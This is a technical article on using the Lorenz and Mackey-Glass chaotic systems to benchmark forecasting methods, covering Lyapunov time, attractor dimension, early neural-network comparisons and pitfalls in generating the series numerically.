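# The Mackey-Glass and Lorenz Chaotic Systems as Benchmarks for Time-Series Forecasters, and Their Limits

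## The two equations and what chaos means for a forecaster

The Lorenz system (1963), from meteorology, and the Mackey-Glass equation (1977), from physiology, are short mathematical models whose solutions keep fluctuating irregularly, although neither contains any randomness. For about four decades, researchers have used both to test forecasting methods. They run one of the models on a computer, give a forecasting method the first part of the output, and compare its predictions with the rest.

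A time series is a list of values in time order. A forecast estimates future values from past ones, and its horizon is how far ahead it reaches. The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects its future. A pendulum's state is its angle and velocity. A photograph shows only the angle, so nobody can tell from it which way the pendulum will move next. The Mackey-Glass and Lorenz equations are deterministic, meaning that the same state always leads to the same future, so someone who knew the rule and the exact state could forecast as far ahead as they liked. Real forecasters know the state only approximately, and usually have to infer the rule from data as well.

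### The Lorenz system

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, wanted a simple example of a fluid model that never repeats itself. He started from a layer of fluid with a warm bottom and a cool top. A small temperature difference leaves the fluid at rest. A larger one makes warm fluid rise and cold fluid sink, so that the layer turns over in rolls; this is convection. Barry Saltzman had already described the motion with a longer set of equations, and in some of his runs all but three of the variables died away while those three kept fluctuating. Lorenz kept the three:

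dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x measures how fast the fluid turns over, and its sign gives the direction of rotation. y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and z is how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The constant σ describes the fluid, β the shape of the rolls, and ρ the strength of the heating relative to the level at which convection begins. Lorenz, who wrote r and b for ρ and β, set σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. Wringe, Trefzer and Stepney (2024), in *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks*, give the same values as the usual choice in forecasting tests.

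ρ is set to 28 so that the fluid can settle neither at rest nor into a steady roll. The equations allow two states of steady convection, one for each direction of rotation, which at this value lie at x = y = ±8.49 and z = 27. Both become unstable once ρ passes 24.74.

Lorenz computed the solution in steps of 0.01 time units, each of which took his computer about a second. Starting close to rest, the solution made one large swing, came near one of the steady states, and oscillated about it with slowly growing amplitude for about 1,500 steps. Then it crossed to the other steady state, made one circuit there, and came back. After that, y changed sign at irregular intervals, after one, two, three or more swings. Plotted with x, y and z as coordinates, the solution moves back and forth between two spirals that form the familiar butterfly wings. A typical circuit of either spiral takes about 0.7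 time units.

Solutions that began well away from the two spirals soon joined them. The spirals form an attractor, a set of states that a system settles into and then keeps moving through. Lorenz also calculated how strongly it attracts. Over a single circuit, any small cloud of starting states shrinks to about 0.00007 of its original volume. The cloud becomes a thin sheet rather than a point, stretching in one direction while it flattens in another.

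The stretching ruins forecasts, and Lorenz found a simple way to show it. He plotted each peak of z against the next, and the points fell on a single curve with a sharp tip. He remarked that an investigator who knew nothing of the equations could use such a curve to forecast the next peak from the last one, then the peak after that, and so on. But the curve appeared to be steeper than 45 degrees everywhere, so a small error in one peak becomes a larger error in the next. In a simplified version of the curve, with straight sides of slope 2 and −2, the error exactly doubles with each peak and is 1,024 times as large after ten.

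Sensitive dependence means that two states with an imperceptible difference develop into very different ones. Chaos is bounded, non-repeating behaviour in a deterministic system with this property. Lorenz did not use the word. It acquired its modern technical sense only in 1975, according to *The Mackey-Glass models, 40 years later* (Roussel, 2018).

Lorenz gave a second argument that requires no equations. Suppose observers record weather on two occasions, the differences are within the error of their instruments, and the weather then develops differently. No forecasting scheme working from those observations could have been right both times. The argument applies to both neural networks and meteorologists, whether or not the atmosphere is deterministic.

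The three equations describe real fluids poorly. Lorenz expected them to be realistic only when the heating barely exceeds the level needed for convection. Farmer (1982), in *Chaotic Attractors of an Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical System*, called their significance for fluid flow "metaphorical rather than predictive". People use the system to test forecasters because it is chaotic, regardless of how well it describes convection.

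### The Mackey-Glass equation

Michael Mackey and Leon Glass, both in the physiology department at McGill University, were looking for chaos in the body's own control systems. As Roussel recounts, their 1977 paper ran to under three pages and contained three models, one of breathing and two of blood-cell production. One of the blood-cell models turned out to be chaotic, and it is the one that now carries their names:

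dx/dt = β·x(t − τ) / (1 + x(t − τ)ⁿ) − γ·x(t)

The variable x is the concentration of blood cells in circulation, relative to a reference level. The last term says that cells disappear at a rate γ. The first term is production, and the important thing about it is the delay τ. The body responds to a shortage of cells by making more, but new cells take days to mature, so the cells entering the blood today answer to a count that is out of date. (The β in this equation is a production rate and has nothing to do with the β in the Lorenz system.)

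As the earlier cell count increases, production first rises and then falls. *Mackey-Glass equation* (Glass and Mackey, 2009) explains that someone with very few cells is too sick to make many, while someone with a great many needs hardly any more. The exponent n controls how abruptly production drops past its peak.

The standard constants are β = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and n = 10, with τ = 17 or τ = 30. With these values, production peaks when the earlier count is about 0.8 and balances loss at x = 1, where production falls steeply as the earlier count rises. A slight surplus of cells therefore cuts production sharply, but only after a delay τ, when the cut may no longer be appropriate.

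Farmer studied how the system's behaviour changes as the delay τ lengthens. Up to τ = 4.53 the count settles at 1. Beyond that it oscillates regularly, until at τ = 13.3 it starts to repeat every two swings instead of every one, and soon afterwards every four, then eight. The doubling is complete by τ = 16.8, and above that value most delays produce chaos, with some regular oscillations scattered in between. Mackey and Glass proposed that some illnesses consist of an intact control system running with one parameter out of range. In one form of leukaemia, for example, cells take longer than normal to mature.

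A delay of 17 is thus only just past the onset of chaos. The series is a run of humps, each roughly 50 time units long, whose heights and shapes vary without ever quite repeating. A short piece could easily be mistaken for a periodic signal. Farmer found that its power spectrum, which shows how much of the movement occurs at each frequency, has fairly sharp peaks, like those of a regular oscillation, on a broad background. At longer delays the peaks become less pronounced and the series moves on more time scales at once. Herbert Jaeger, who introduced one of the neural networks most often tested on this equation, used delays of 17 and 30. Wringe and colleagues describe his τ = 17 series as mildly chaotic and quote his own word, "wildly", for τ = 30.

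The two systems differ most in what counts as their state. The Lorenz system consists of ordinary differential equations, in which the present values fix the present rates of change, so three numbers are enough to start it. The Mackey-Glass equation is a delay differential equation, in which the rate of change of x also depends on its value a time τ ago. Continuing the solution for a further time τ requires every value of x over the previous interval of length τ. Two histories can both end at x = 0.9 and then diverge because the curves leading up to that point were different. The state is therefore the whole curve over that interval, which contains infinitely many numbers. A computer simulation approximates the curve with samples; in one of Farmer's simulations, at τ = 16.8, the state was a list of 336 values.

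The original evidence for chaos in both systems was numerical. Lorenz said that his conclusions rested on a finite run and were not proved, and Glass and Mackey noted in 2009 that nobody had yet proved that their equation is chaotic.

### How fast an error grows

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures sensitive dependence as the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. Farmer's definition starts from a tiny ball of states around a starting point. As the system runs, the ball stretches in some directions and shrinks in others, becoming an ellipsoid. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the ellipsoid's longest axis to the ball's initial radius, divided by the elapsed time, converges to λ over a long run if the ball is small enough. The course note *Lyapunov exponents*, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, defines chaos as bounded motion with a positive λ.

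If δ₀ is a small error in the state at the start, then after a time t the error is about

δ(t) ≈ δ₀·exp(λt)

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72. For the Lorenz system with the standard constants, λ is about 0.906, so the Lyapunov time is about 1.1 time units, or roughly one and a half circuits of a spiral. At this rate, an error grows by a factor of about 1.9 over one circuit of 0.7 time units, close to the doubling in Lorenz's simplified curve.

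Suppose a forecaster has a perfect copy of the Lorenz equations but a starting state that is wrong by 0.001. For the error to reach 1, it has to grow a thousandfold, which takes about 6.9 Lyapunov times because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. In the system's own units that is 6.9/0.906, or about 7.6, which is roughly eleven circuits. Each tenfold improvement in the measurement extends the forecast horizon by the same 2.3 Lyapunov times, or about 2.5 time units. In practice, this is what it means to call chaotic systems unpredictable at long range.

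The Lyapunov time is therefore a unit of measurement, not a limit. How long a forecast lasts depends on the size of the initial error and on how much error the user will tolerate. In the example, forecasts last for seven Lyapunov times, although the Santa Cruz course note links the Lyapunov time to a "predictability horizon", which can suggest that they fail after one.

The formula holds only while the error is small, because two trajectories on the same attractor can never be further apart than the attractor is wide. In the Lorenz system, x ranges between about −20 and 20, so a forecast with an error of 1 is still usable. The Mackey-Glass series at τ = 17 stays between about 0.4 and 1.3, so an error of 1 is impossible for any forecast that stays in that range. λ is also an average over the whole attractor, so a Lorenz forecast that starts just before nearby trajectories separate onto different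 spirals can go wrong much sooner than one that starts in the middle of a long run on one spiral. The forecaster in the example had the true equations, but a method that has learned an approximate rule from data adds a small new error at every step, while the earlier errors keep growing.

Published values of λ for Mackey-Glass at τ = 17 disagree. Farmer computed 0.007, which corresponds to a Lyapunov time of about 143 time units. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), a test suite for brain-inspired computing, uses an estimate of 197 time units, or a λ of about 0.0051. Farmer's figure has only one significant digit, but rounding can account for a Lyapunov time of at most 154, so it explains only part of the gap. The disagreement affects comparisons between results, because the same forecast, accurate for 1,000 time units, lasts 7.0 Lyapunov times using Farmer's figure and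 5.1 using the *NeuroBench* estimate.

By either figure, errors grow slowly in the τ = 17 series. One Lyapunov time covers about three or four of its humps, compared with one and a half circuits in the Lorenz system. An error of 0.001 takes between 660 and 910 time units, or well over a dozen humps, to grow to 0.1. Farmer found that λ peaks at a delay of about 24, where errors double roughly once per oscillation, and noted that the Lorenz equations reach the same maximum rate.

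### An infinite state on a thin attractor

The Mackey-Glass series can be forecast from a handful of past values, even though the state of the equation is a whole curve. This is possible because the curves that occur once the system has settled down make up a very small part of all possible curves. Farmer's paper was mainly about measuring how small that part is.

Farmer measured the dimension of the attractor, which describes how the number of small boxes needed to cover it grows when the width of the boxes is halved. The number doubles for a line and quadruples for a surface. In general it grows by a factor of 2 to the power D, where D is the dimension, and for chaotic attractors D is usually not a whole number. Farmer took a slice through the attractor by recording x(t − 10) and x(t − 20) each time x(t) passed through 0.85. He collected at least 100,000 such points, estimated the slice's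 dimension by counting the occupied squares on finer and finer grids, and added one for the direction of motion. At τ = 17 he got 2.13, give or take 0.03, so the attractor's dimension is only slightly higher than a surface's, even though the attractor lies in a space of infinitely many dimensions.

Farmer checked the dimension using a conjecture by James Kaplan and James Yorke, which derives it from the rates of growth and shrinkage in different directions. The rate in the fastest-growing direction is λ. At τ = 17, his four largest rates were 0.007, 0, −0.071 and −0.15. A small two-dimensional patch spanning the first two directions grows because 0.007 + 0 is positive, but a small three-dimensional volume that also spans the third shrinks because 0.007 + 0 − 0.071 is negative. The dimension must then lie between 2 and 3, and the conjecture gives 2 + 0.007/0.071, or 2.10. This agrees with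 his other estimate to within their errors.

At τ = 30 the conjecture gives a dimension of 3.58. Box-counting could show only that the dimension was above 2.94, because Farmer used two-dimensional slices, which had too few dimensions to measure a larger value. The 3.58 figure therefore depends on the conjecture, which had held up in tests at τ = 17 and τ = 23.

The remaining directions, infinitely many of them, contribute nothing because changes along them die out too quickly. Each direction is a way of altering the stretch of history that makes up the state, and Farmer found that directions later in the list have more bends, about ten for the tenth and about a hundred for the hundredth. Alterations with more bends die out faster, so only a few broad changes to the history survive long enough to affect the future. John Mallet-Paret had already proved that attractors of delay equations of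 this kind have finite dimension, though his theorem does not specify how large the dimension may be.

A forecaster can therefore use several suitably spaced past values of x in place of the whole curve, a technique called delay embedding. The number of values has to exceed the attractor's dimension by some margin. Farmer tried to represent the τ = 17 attractor, whose dimension is barely above two, with three values. At each spacing he tried, separate sheets of the attractor overlapped, so different states looked the same. He concluded that it probably needs at least four values. A longer delay τ requires more values because the dimension grows almost in proportion to τ, reaching about 20 at τ = 350. However, errors grow more slowly, since λ falls roughly as 1/τ.

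### The kinds of forecaster

Forecasting methods differ in how they turn past values into something like a state and in how much they learn from data. The two oldest families, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, are statistical. Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with weights that shrink steadily with age, and its fuller versions do the same for a trend and a seasonal pattern. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. If the series has a trend, ARIMA first replaces it with its step-to-step changes.

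The other forecasters come from machine learning. A recurrent network keeps an internal memory that it updates with each new value, and training adjusts all of its connections. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with fixed random connections, in which, as Wringe and colleagues describe, training sets only the final layer that reads out the forecast. N-BEATS is a deep network without recurrence, built as a stack of blocks. Each block contributes part of the forecast, subtracts the part of the input it has accounted for, and passes on the remainder. A transformer takes in a whole window of past values at once and learns how much weight each should give to every other. A pretrained forecasting model, often a transformer, has learned from a large collection of other series, and its user applies it to a new one without retraining. Its training data may not have included the Lorenz or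 Mackey-Glass systems, so it has to infer how the series moves from the stretch of data it is given.

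## How the equations became forecasting tests, and the case for using them

Both equations served as examples of chaos for years before anyone used them to compare forecasting methods. That changed in 1987, when two pairs of researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory forecast the same Mackey-Glass series by different methods. In *Chaotic time series Part II*, Lillekjendlie, Kugiumtzis and Christophersen (1994) date the forecasting of chaotic series to that year, and by January 1994 they had found more than 50 articles on it.

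### The first tests, 1987 to 1989

Five years after measuring the Mackey-Glass attractor, Farmer worked with Sidorowich on forecasting it. Their paper, *Predicting chaotic time series* (Farmer and Sidorowich, 1987), used a technique called local approximation. It describes each moment by several past values, as in delay embedding, and searches the record for the moments most like the present one. It then fits a simple function to what happened next in those cases and uses that function to make the forecast. Because each forecast gets its own function, many linear functions can together approximate a nonlinear rule. According to Lillekjendlie and colleagues, nonlinear functions gave no significant improvement over linear ones. Farmer and Sidorowich tried the technique on Mackey-Glass and on laboratory measurements of two fluid flows, one of them convection of the kind Lorenz had reduced to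 three equations.

In *Nonlinear Signal Processing Using Neural Networks*, Lapedes and Farber (1987) wanted to show that neural networks could do accurate numerical work, at a time when people mostly trained them on binary symbols. Farmer and Sidorowich, who worked nearby, suggested the Mackey-Glass equation and gave them the program that generated the data. Lapedes and Farber also used the same input spacing as Farmer and Sidorowich so that they could compare results.

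Their network took four values, x(t), x(t − 6), x(t − 12) and x(t − 18), and predicted x at a later time. It had 20 hidden units and was trained on 500 examples at τ = 17. They scored 500 new predictions by NRMSE, the root mean squared error divided by the standard deviation of the true series. Always predicting the mean gives an NRMSE of 1.

They tried two ways to forecast more than 6 time units ahead. In a direct forecast, a separate network learns to jump straight to the chosen time. In a free-running forecast, the network trained to predict 6 units ahead takes its own predictions as inputs and works forward in steps of 6. The free-running forecasts did better, even though they build on their own errors. The rule for a short jump is much smoother than the rule for a long one, and the network learned it so accurately that the errors stayed small through many steps.

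Lapedes and Farber compared the network with a linear method and a sixth-degree polynomial in the same four inputs, which has 210 coefficients, roughly as many as the network had adjustable weights. They reported that the network was more accurate by "orders of magnitude" at long horizons. They also found it about as accurate as local approximation, although it used 500 data points and local approximation had used 10,000 to 20,000. The network took 30 to 60 minutes on a Cray supercomputer for one long-horizon case, while local approximation took a few minutes.

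Martin Casdagli tested five more kinds of function on the 6-unit forecast in 1989. Lillekjendlie and colleagues collected his errors with those of other early studies, all at τ = 17 with four inputs and 500 training examples:

| Method | NRMSE, 6 time units ahead | NRMSE, 84 time units ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| One polynomial for the whole attractor | 0.011 | – |
| Radial basis functions | 0.011 | 0.158 |
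| Local quadratic functions | 0.013 | – |
| Local linear functions | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| One ratio of polynomials | 0.072 | – |
| Copying what followed the most similar past stretch | – | 0.251 |

The 6-unit errors come from Casdagli, except for the network's, which comes from Lapedes and Farber. The 84-unit errors come from other studies, published between 1988 and 1992. Most of the figures come from the inventors of the methods, who presumably tuned them well, and the test sets varied in size. Radial basis functions build the forecast from terms that depend only on the distance between the present state and chosen reference states.

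The polynomial forecasts as well as the network 6 time units ahead, so the network's large advantage over polynomials appears only in free-running forecasts, where the polynomial's predictions diverged. The network's advantage over the linear method must be smaller than "orders of magnitude" suggests, at least 84 time units ahead. A sensible linear forecast has an error no greater than about 1, so a network with an error of 0.05 can beat it by a factor of about 20 at most.

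Even 84 time units is a short horizon for this series. It is 0.4 to 0.6 Lyapunov times, depending on the published exponent used, and a small error grows by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 over that time. The differences between methods in the right-hand column therefore come mostly from how well each method learned the rule, and only slightly from chaos.

The Lorenz system came into these comparisons a little later, although Lorenz had pointed out in 1963 that one could forecast its peaks from a curve. Lillekjendlie and colleagues list studies by Paul Linsay, who forecast the system in 1991 by interpolating between similar past states, and James Elsner, who forecast it in 1992 with a neural network as a way of telling chaos from noise.

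### A contest on measured data

By the early 1990s there were many new forecasting methods but few fair comparisons between them. Gershenfeld and Weigend (1993) wrote that unreliable results, and the difficulty of relating the new methods' performance to that of established ones, were holding the new methods back. To address this, they organized a competition through the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, in which entrants worked from a shared pool of six data sets. These included heart and breathing measurements, exchange rates, a computer-generated series and Bach's last, unfinished fugue.

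The best-known task used the fluctuating brightness of a laser. Entrants received 1,000 values, without being told what they were, and had to predict the next 100. The physicist William Gilpin later estimated that those 100 values spanned about one Lyapunov time. Eric Wan of Stanford University won. His *Time Series Prediction by Using a Connectionist Network with Internal Delay Lines* (1994) describes a neural network in which every connection stores a short history of earlier signals. He trained it to predict one step ahead from the true past values, then had it forecast from its own predictions.

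Wan's entry had a normalised squared error of 0.0273 (an NRMSE of about 0.17). Wan used the network's free-running forecast for the first 75 values but replaced the last 25 with smoothed values. Free-running for all 100 values gave a squared error of 0.0551, about twice as large. The error over the first 50 values was only 0.0061, so most of the error came in the second half. The competition scored forecasts on a single stretch of 100 values, so its results do not show how much the ranking would have changed if the record had stopped somewhere else.

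The laser was a real physical system, which brought its own difficulties. In *Does a meeting in Santa Fe imply chaos*, Leonard Smith noted that the instrument recorded brightness only as whole numbers from 0 to 255. He thought it premature to conclude from the 1,000 values alone that the laser was chaotic, even if it was. He also found an anomaly in the continuation of the series. In general, he wrote, an anomaly can mean that a sensor has failed or that the system itself has changed. Neither doubt arises with a series computed from a known equation.

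### Benchmarks and problems

Wringe and colleagues, writing about reservoir computers, separate two uses of the same data that the word "benchmark" can cover. They call anything one gives a forecaster to do a "task". A task is a problem if the researcher wants the answer, and a benchmark if the researcher wants to know how good the forecaster is. They would tell the two apart by what the author is arguing, not by how often the task appears in the literature, although a problem that many people tackle with the same kind of method can become a benchmark.

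By this test, forecasting a standard Mackey-Glass or Lorenz series is almost always a benchmark. Nobody needs a neural network to find the next value, because running the equation gives it. Lapedes and Farber, in *How Neural Nets Work*, say that they used Mackey-Glass "solely for illustrative purposes", and that they picked it because Farmer and Sidorowich had. This was a good reason, since the point was to compare two methods. But an error of, say, 0.01 on Mackey-Glass is informative only next to another method's error on the same task, while the same error on the laser series might be useful to someone who works with the laser.

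### The reasons for using generated chaos

Gilpin (2021), in *Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelling*, makes three arguments for using chaotic systems as benchmarks. First, their complexity comes from their mathematical structure rather than from a convoluted presentation of something simple. Second, existing collections of time series mostly contain whatever was available or useful, so they may not cover the range of behaviour a series can show. Third, researchers who have the equations can generate new data and relate a forecaster's performance to the mechanism behind the series.

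The complaint about existing collections supports testing on many chaotic systems, but gives little support to testing on one or two. Gilpin warns that the habit of using single systems such as Lorenz may undermine generality, and he assembled 131 systems in response. The other arguments, and several from other researchers, do apply to Lorenz and Mackey-Glass individually.

**An equation can generate unlimited data.** The Santa Fe entrants had 1,000 laser values and one stretch to forecast. With an equation, a researcher can test on hundreds of separate stretches and report how much the error varies, or plot error against the amount of training data. Wringe and colleagues add that a reservoir computer needs an opening stretch of input to clear the effects of its earlier state. This uses up scarce measurements, but an equation can easily generate the extra values.

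Plentiful data can also hide how much data a method needs. Local approximation and the neural network were about equally accurate in 1987, but anyone with only 500 measurements would still have had good reason to prefer the network. A long run also makes the task easier in a way that few real series do. As Lillekjendlie and colleagues explain, a long enough trajectory passes close to every part of the attractor, so each new state lies near some state in the training data. The forecaster therefore has to interpolate between familiar cases and is never tested on conditions unlike those in its training data.

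The rule that generates the data and the true values are known exactly, so measurement error adds nothing to a forecast's error, and what a forecaster learned can be compared with the true rule. Lapedes and Farber did this with a simpler chaotic series, the logistic map, in which each value x is followed by 4x(1 − x). Their network had five hidden units and reached an NRMSE of 0.00014 on one-step forecasts. They wrote out the formula it had learned and plotted it beside the true parabola. The two curves were virtually identical between 0 and 1, where all the data lie. This match is much stronger evidence that the network found the rule than a low error alone.

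Even so, the rule is not necessarily typical of those behind real series. In a later comparison by Casdagli, which Lillekjendlie and colleagues reproduce, local linear models had an error of 0.03 on Mackey-Glass, compared with 0.4 for a single linear model, but they did worse than the single model on the brain waves of a resting patient.

**Adjustable difficulty.** A researcher can make the Mackey-Glass attractor more complicated by lengthening only the delay. Lapedes and Farber ran their comparison at delays of 17 and 30 and found the free-running network's advantage even clearer at 30. Such experiments can show where a method's forecasts begin to deteriorate. At long delays, however, the dimension keeps rising while errors grow more slowly, so a longer delay doesn't make forecasting harder in every respect.

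**Known mathematical properties.** The Lyapunov exponent indicates how fast even an excellent forecast should deteriorate, so a forecast that deteriorates much faster probably comes from a poor model. Researchers can also check whether a model reproduces the exponent and the distribution of states. Lillekjendlie and colleagues cite work by Henry Abarbanel and others in which models trained to minimise forecast error often failed to reproduce either.

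The same knowledge can give a forecaster an advantage it would not have in practice. Floris Takens's theorem guarantees that 2D + 1 past values are enough for an attractor of dimension D, and at least D are needed. For τ = 17, D is 2.1, so Lapedes and Farber could choose anywhere from three to about five inputs, and they used four. Someone with a new set of measurements would first have to estimate D from them.

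A chaotic series never repeats exactly, so a forecaster cannot score perfectly by memorising a cycle, as it could with a periodic series. But the series often comes close to repeating, and a method can exploit this without learning any rule. One such method, which Lorenz proposed for weather in 1969, finds the most similar past stretch and copies what followed it. On Mackey-Glass, it gave an NRMSE of 0.251 at 84 time units, which was the worst result in the table but still far better than forecasting the mean.

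**Small size.** A Mackey-Glass test supplies one number at a time and needs only one number back. This suits experimental hardware, which may have few inputs and outputs. Wringe and colleagues describe reservoir computers made from a bucket of water, carbon nanotubes and a robot modelled on an octopus arm. A decent forecast from such a device shows that the material can do some useful computation, and gives a score to compare with those of other devices. A one-variable test cannot show whether the device would still work with hundreds of inputs.

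### Memory and tracking

The two equations also make different demands on a forecaster, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

Mackey-Glass tests memory because of its delay. Lapedes and Farber chose inputs that span this delay. For τ = 17, they used four values spaced 6 time units apart, which reach back 18 units, and for τ = 30 they used six, which reach back exactly 30. A recurrent network or reservoir computer that receives one value at a time has to hold the equivalent information internally. If its memory fades too soon, it will forecast badly even if it can fit curves well.

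Lapedes and Farber chose the equation partly because its state is infinite-dimensional, as in the equations of fluids and other systems that extend through space. The resemblance is limited at τ = 17, because four past values are enough for an accurate forecast there but would hardly be enough for a turbulent fluid.

A forecaster that sees x, y and z needs no memory to predict the Lorenz system. The system then tests whether the forecaster can learn how each state leads to the next accurately enough to keep a free-running forecast on the correct spiral.

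Many tests reveal only x, which turns the task into one of working out hidden variables. The equations show how this is possible. With σ = 10, the first equation rearranges to

y = x + (dx/dt)/10

so the value of x and its rate of change together give y. With ρ = 28, the second then gives

z = 28 − (y + dy/dt)/x

Finding dy/dt requires the second derivative of x. Three closely spaced values of x, if free of noise, are enough to estimate its first and second derivatives, and therefore y and z. The forecaster is not given these formulas, but they show that it needs only a short stretch of the past. They also show that forecasting will be harder when x is close to zero, as the solution crosses from one spiral to the other, because the formula for z divides by x and so turns a slight error in the other terms into a large error in z.

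## Producing the series: parameters, numerical integration and sampling

A differential equation gives rates of change, but a forecasting test needs a list of numbers. To produce that list, a researcher has to choose the constants, a starting state, an integration method and step size, how much of the early output to discard, how often to record a value, and how to rescale the result. Some of these choices change how hard the test is, and a wrong constant can remove the chaos altogether.

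### A Lorenz series

Wringe and colleagues describe a full recipe for Mackey-Glass, but for Lorenz they give only the usual constants. The following procedure is a reasonable default:

1. Set σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. Enter β as a fraction, because rounding it to 2.67 is enough to put the solution on a different path within about ten time units.
2. Start from almost any state, such as x = y = z = 1. The exceptions are the steady states and the line x = y = 0, where the equations hold x and y at zero for ever.
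3. Integrate with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method and a step of 0.01 or less.
4. Discard the first 50 time units. Most solutions reach the attractor much sooner, but one that starts close to rest, as Lorenz's did, can take about 15.
5. Record a value at a fixed interval. An interval of 0.05 gives about 14 values per circuit.
6. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, taking both from the training data alone.

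The Runge-Kutta method in step 3 improves on the simplest method, Euler's, which multiplies the present rate of change by the time step and adds the result to the present state. Euler's method ignores any change in the rate during the time step. Fourth-order Runge-Kutta calculates the rate once at the start of the time step, twice at the midpoint and once at the end, then moves the state using a weighted average that counts the midpoint rates double. Halving the time step cuts the error by a factor of about 2 for Euler's method and about 16 for Runge-Kutta.

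Equations copied from a paper also need checking. Wringe and colleagues print the first Lorenz equation as dx/dt = σ(x − y) instead of σ(y − x). In the correct system, the volume of a small cloud of states changes at the relative rate −σ − 1 − β, or −13.7, so the cloud shrinks onto the attractor. With the sign reversed, the rate is σ − 1 − β, or +6.3. The cloud then grows, there is no attractor, and almost every solution diverges to infinity. Anyone who coded this version would notice at once, so the mistake is less dangerous than one that still gives a plausible curve.

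### A Mackey-Glass series

A delay equation needs a starting history, and Glass and Mackey used a simple one, x = 0.5 at all times before zero.

The recipe that many later papers follow is Jaeger's. As Wringe and colleagues describe it, he set β = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and n = 10, with τ = 17 or 30, and applied Euler's method with a step of 0.1:

x(t + 0.1) = x(t) + 0.1·[0.2·x(t − τ) / (1 + x(t − τ)¹⁰) − 0.1·x(t)]

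At τ = 17 the program has to store the last 170 values as well as the present one. Jaeger kept every tenth value, or one per time unit, and replaced each with tanh(x − 1). For each delay he made one series of 3,000 values and one of 21,000.

The last step moves the series to a range that suits a neural network, with values between about −0.54 and 0.29 at τ = 17. It also shrinks errors by an amount that depends on x, from almost nothing near x = 1 to almost 30% at x = 0.4, near the bottom of the range. Researchers should therefore convert the forecasts back before comparing their errors with those from an untransformed series.

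A constant history makes it easy to check how accurate the integration is. For the first 17 time units the delayed value is always 0.5, so production is constant and the exact solution is a simple exponential curve. Comparing it with three numerical solutions at t = 17 gives:

| Method | Step | x at t = 17 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1 | 0.9158 | 0.0079 |
| Euler | 0.1 | 0.9086 | 0.0008 |
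| Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | 1 | 0.9079 | 0.0000001 |

The Euler row with a step of 1 matters because people do use it. *Prediction of chaotic time series with NAR neural network* (Potocnik, 2012) is a course exercise whose program computes the series in whole time units from 18 listed starting values. This works as an exercise, but the large step acts like a change in the constants. Over one time unit it removes 10% of the cells, whereas continuous loss at a rate of 0.1 would remove 9.5%, so the loss runs about 5% too fast, and production speeds up in proportion. The method also holds the delayed value fixed during each step, which makes it half a step too old on average. By this reckoning, Potocnik's series should behave roughly like an accurate one with a delay of 18.4, and Jaeger's like one with a delay of 17.1.

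Runge-Kutta is harder to apply after the first 17 time units, because its midpoint rates require delayed values at half-steps, which the program has not stored. Some programs reuse the value from the start of the step, which loses most of the method's accuracy. Linear interpolation between stored values is better, but halving the step still reduces the error only fourfold instead of sixteenfold.

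Dedicated delay-equation solvers avoid this by storing the past as a smooth curve. They can also handle kinks in the solution. With a constant history, the slope of x jumps from 0 to 0.05 at time zero, and the jump returns in a milder form after each delay, first in the curvature and then in higher derivatives. Wolfram's *Delay Differential Equations*, which documents one such solver, has separate sections on these discontinuities and on storing the history. Yik and colleagues used another solver, the JiTCDDE library, for the *NeuroBench* series.

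The discarded stretch should be longer for Mackey-Glass than for Lorenz. Farmer's rates for τ = 17 imply that a deviation from the attractor shrinks on average by a factor of e every 14 time units. Dropping 100 time units, as Potocnik does, reduces the deviation to about a thousandth. Dropping 1,000 makes it negligible and takes very little computation. This stretch is separate from the washout, the opening stretch of input that a reservoir computer needs.

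### When the constants are wrong

Wringe and colleagues noticed that Glass and Mackey's article gives two sets of parameters for a series described as chaotic. The text has β = 0.2, γ = 0.1, τ = 2 and n = 9.65, while the figure captions have β = 2 and γ = 1 with the same τ and n. When they ran both versions, the series settled to a constant value with the parameters in the text and was chaotic with those in the captions.

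The constants in the captions describe nearly the same system as the usual ones, but in different units of time. Rescaling time to s = 10t leaves the curve itself unchanged. It divides the rates by ten, so β = 2 and γ = 1 become 0.2 and 0.1, and multiplies the delay by ten, so τ = 2 becomes 20.

Only n, the ratio β/γ and the product γτ affect the shape of the solution. γτ is 2 in the captions, between Jaeger's values of 1.7 and 3, but 0.2 in the text. Farmer found that the cell count settles at delays up to 4.53 (a γτ of 0.45), so the solution at the text's value should be constant.

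Changing the unit of time changes the value of every quantity that involves time. In the captions' units, the Lyapunov exponent is ten times as large, a sampling interval of 1 covers half the delay, compared with a twentieth at τ = 20, and an Euler step of 0.1 is as coarse as Potocnik's step of 1. A researcher who takes the constants from one paper and the step from another can easily use a step ten times too large or too small.

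Software defaults can cause the same problem. *Delayed Flows Main Functions*, documentation for the Python library teaspoon, describes the Mackey-Glass function with n = 9.65, but the default in the code is 7.75. Glass and Mackey's figures show that at n = 7.75 the solution repeats every two swings. Anyone who relied on the default would be testing forecasters on a periodic series.

Small parameter changes within the chaotic range can alter the dynamics. Glass and Mackey found chaos at n = 9.65 but a solution that repeats every three swings at n = 9.7056, less than 1% away. For the standard constants, Yik and colleagues estimate Lyapunov times of 197, 138, 315 and 131 time units at delays of 17, 18, 19 and 20. Potocnik's effective delay of about 18.4 lies between 18 and 19, where the estimate more than doubles, so the published Lyapunov time for τ = 17 may be badly wrong for his series.

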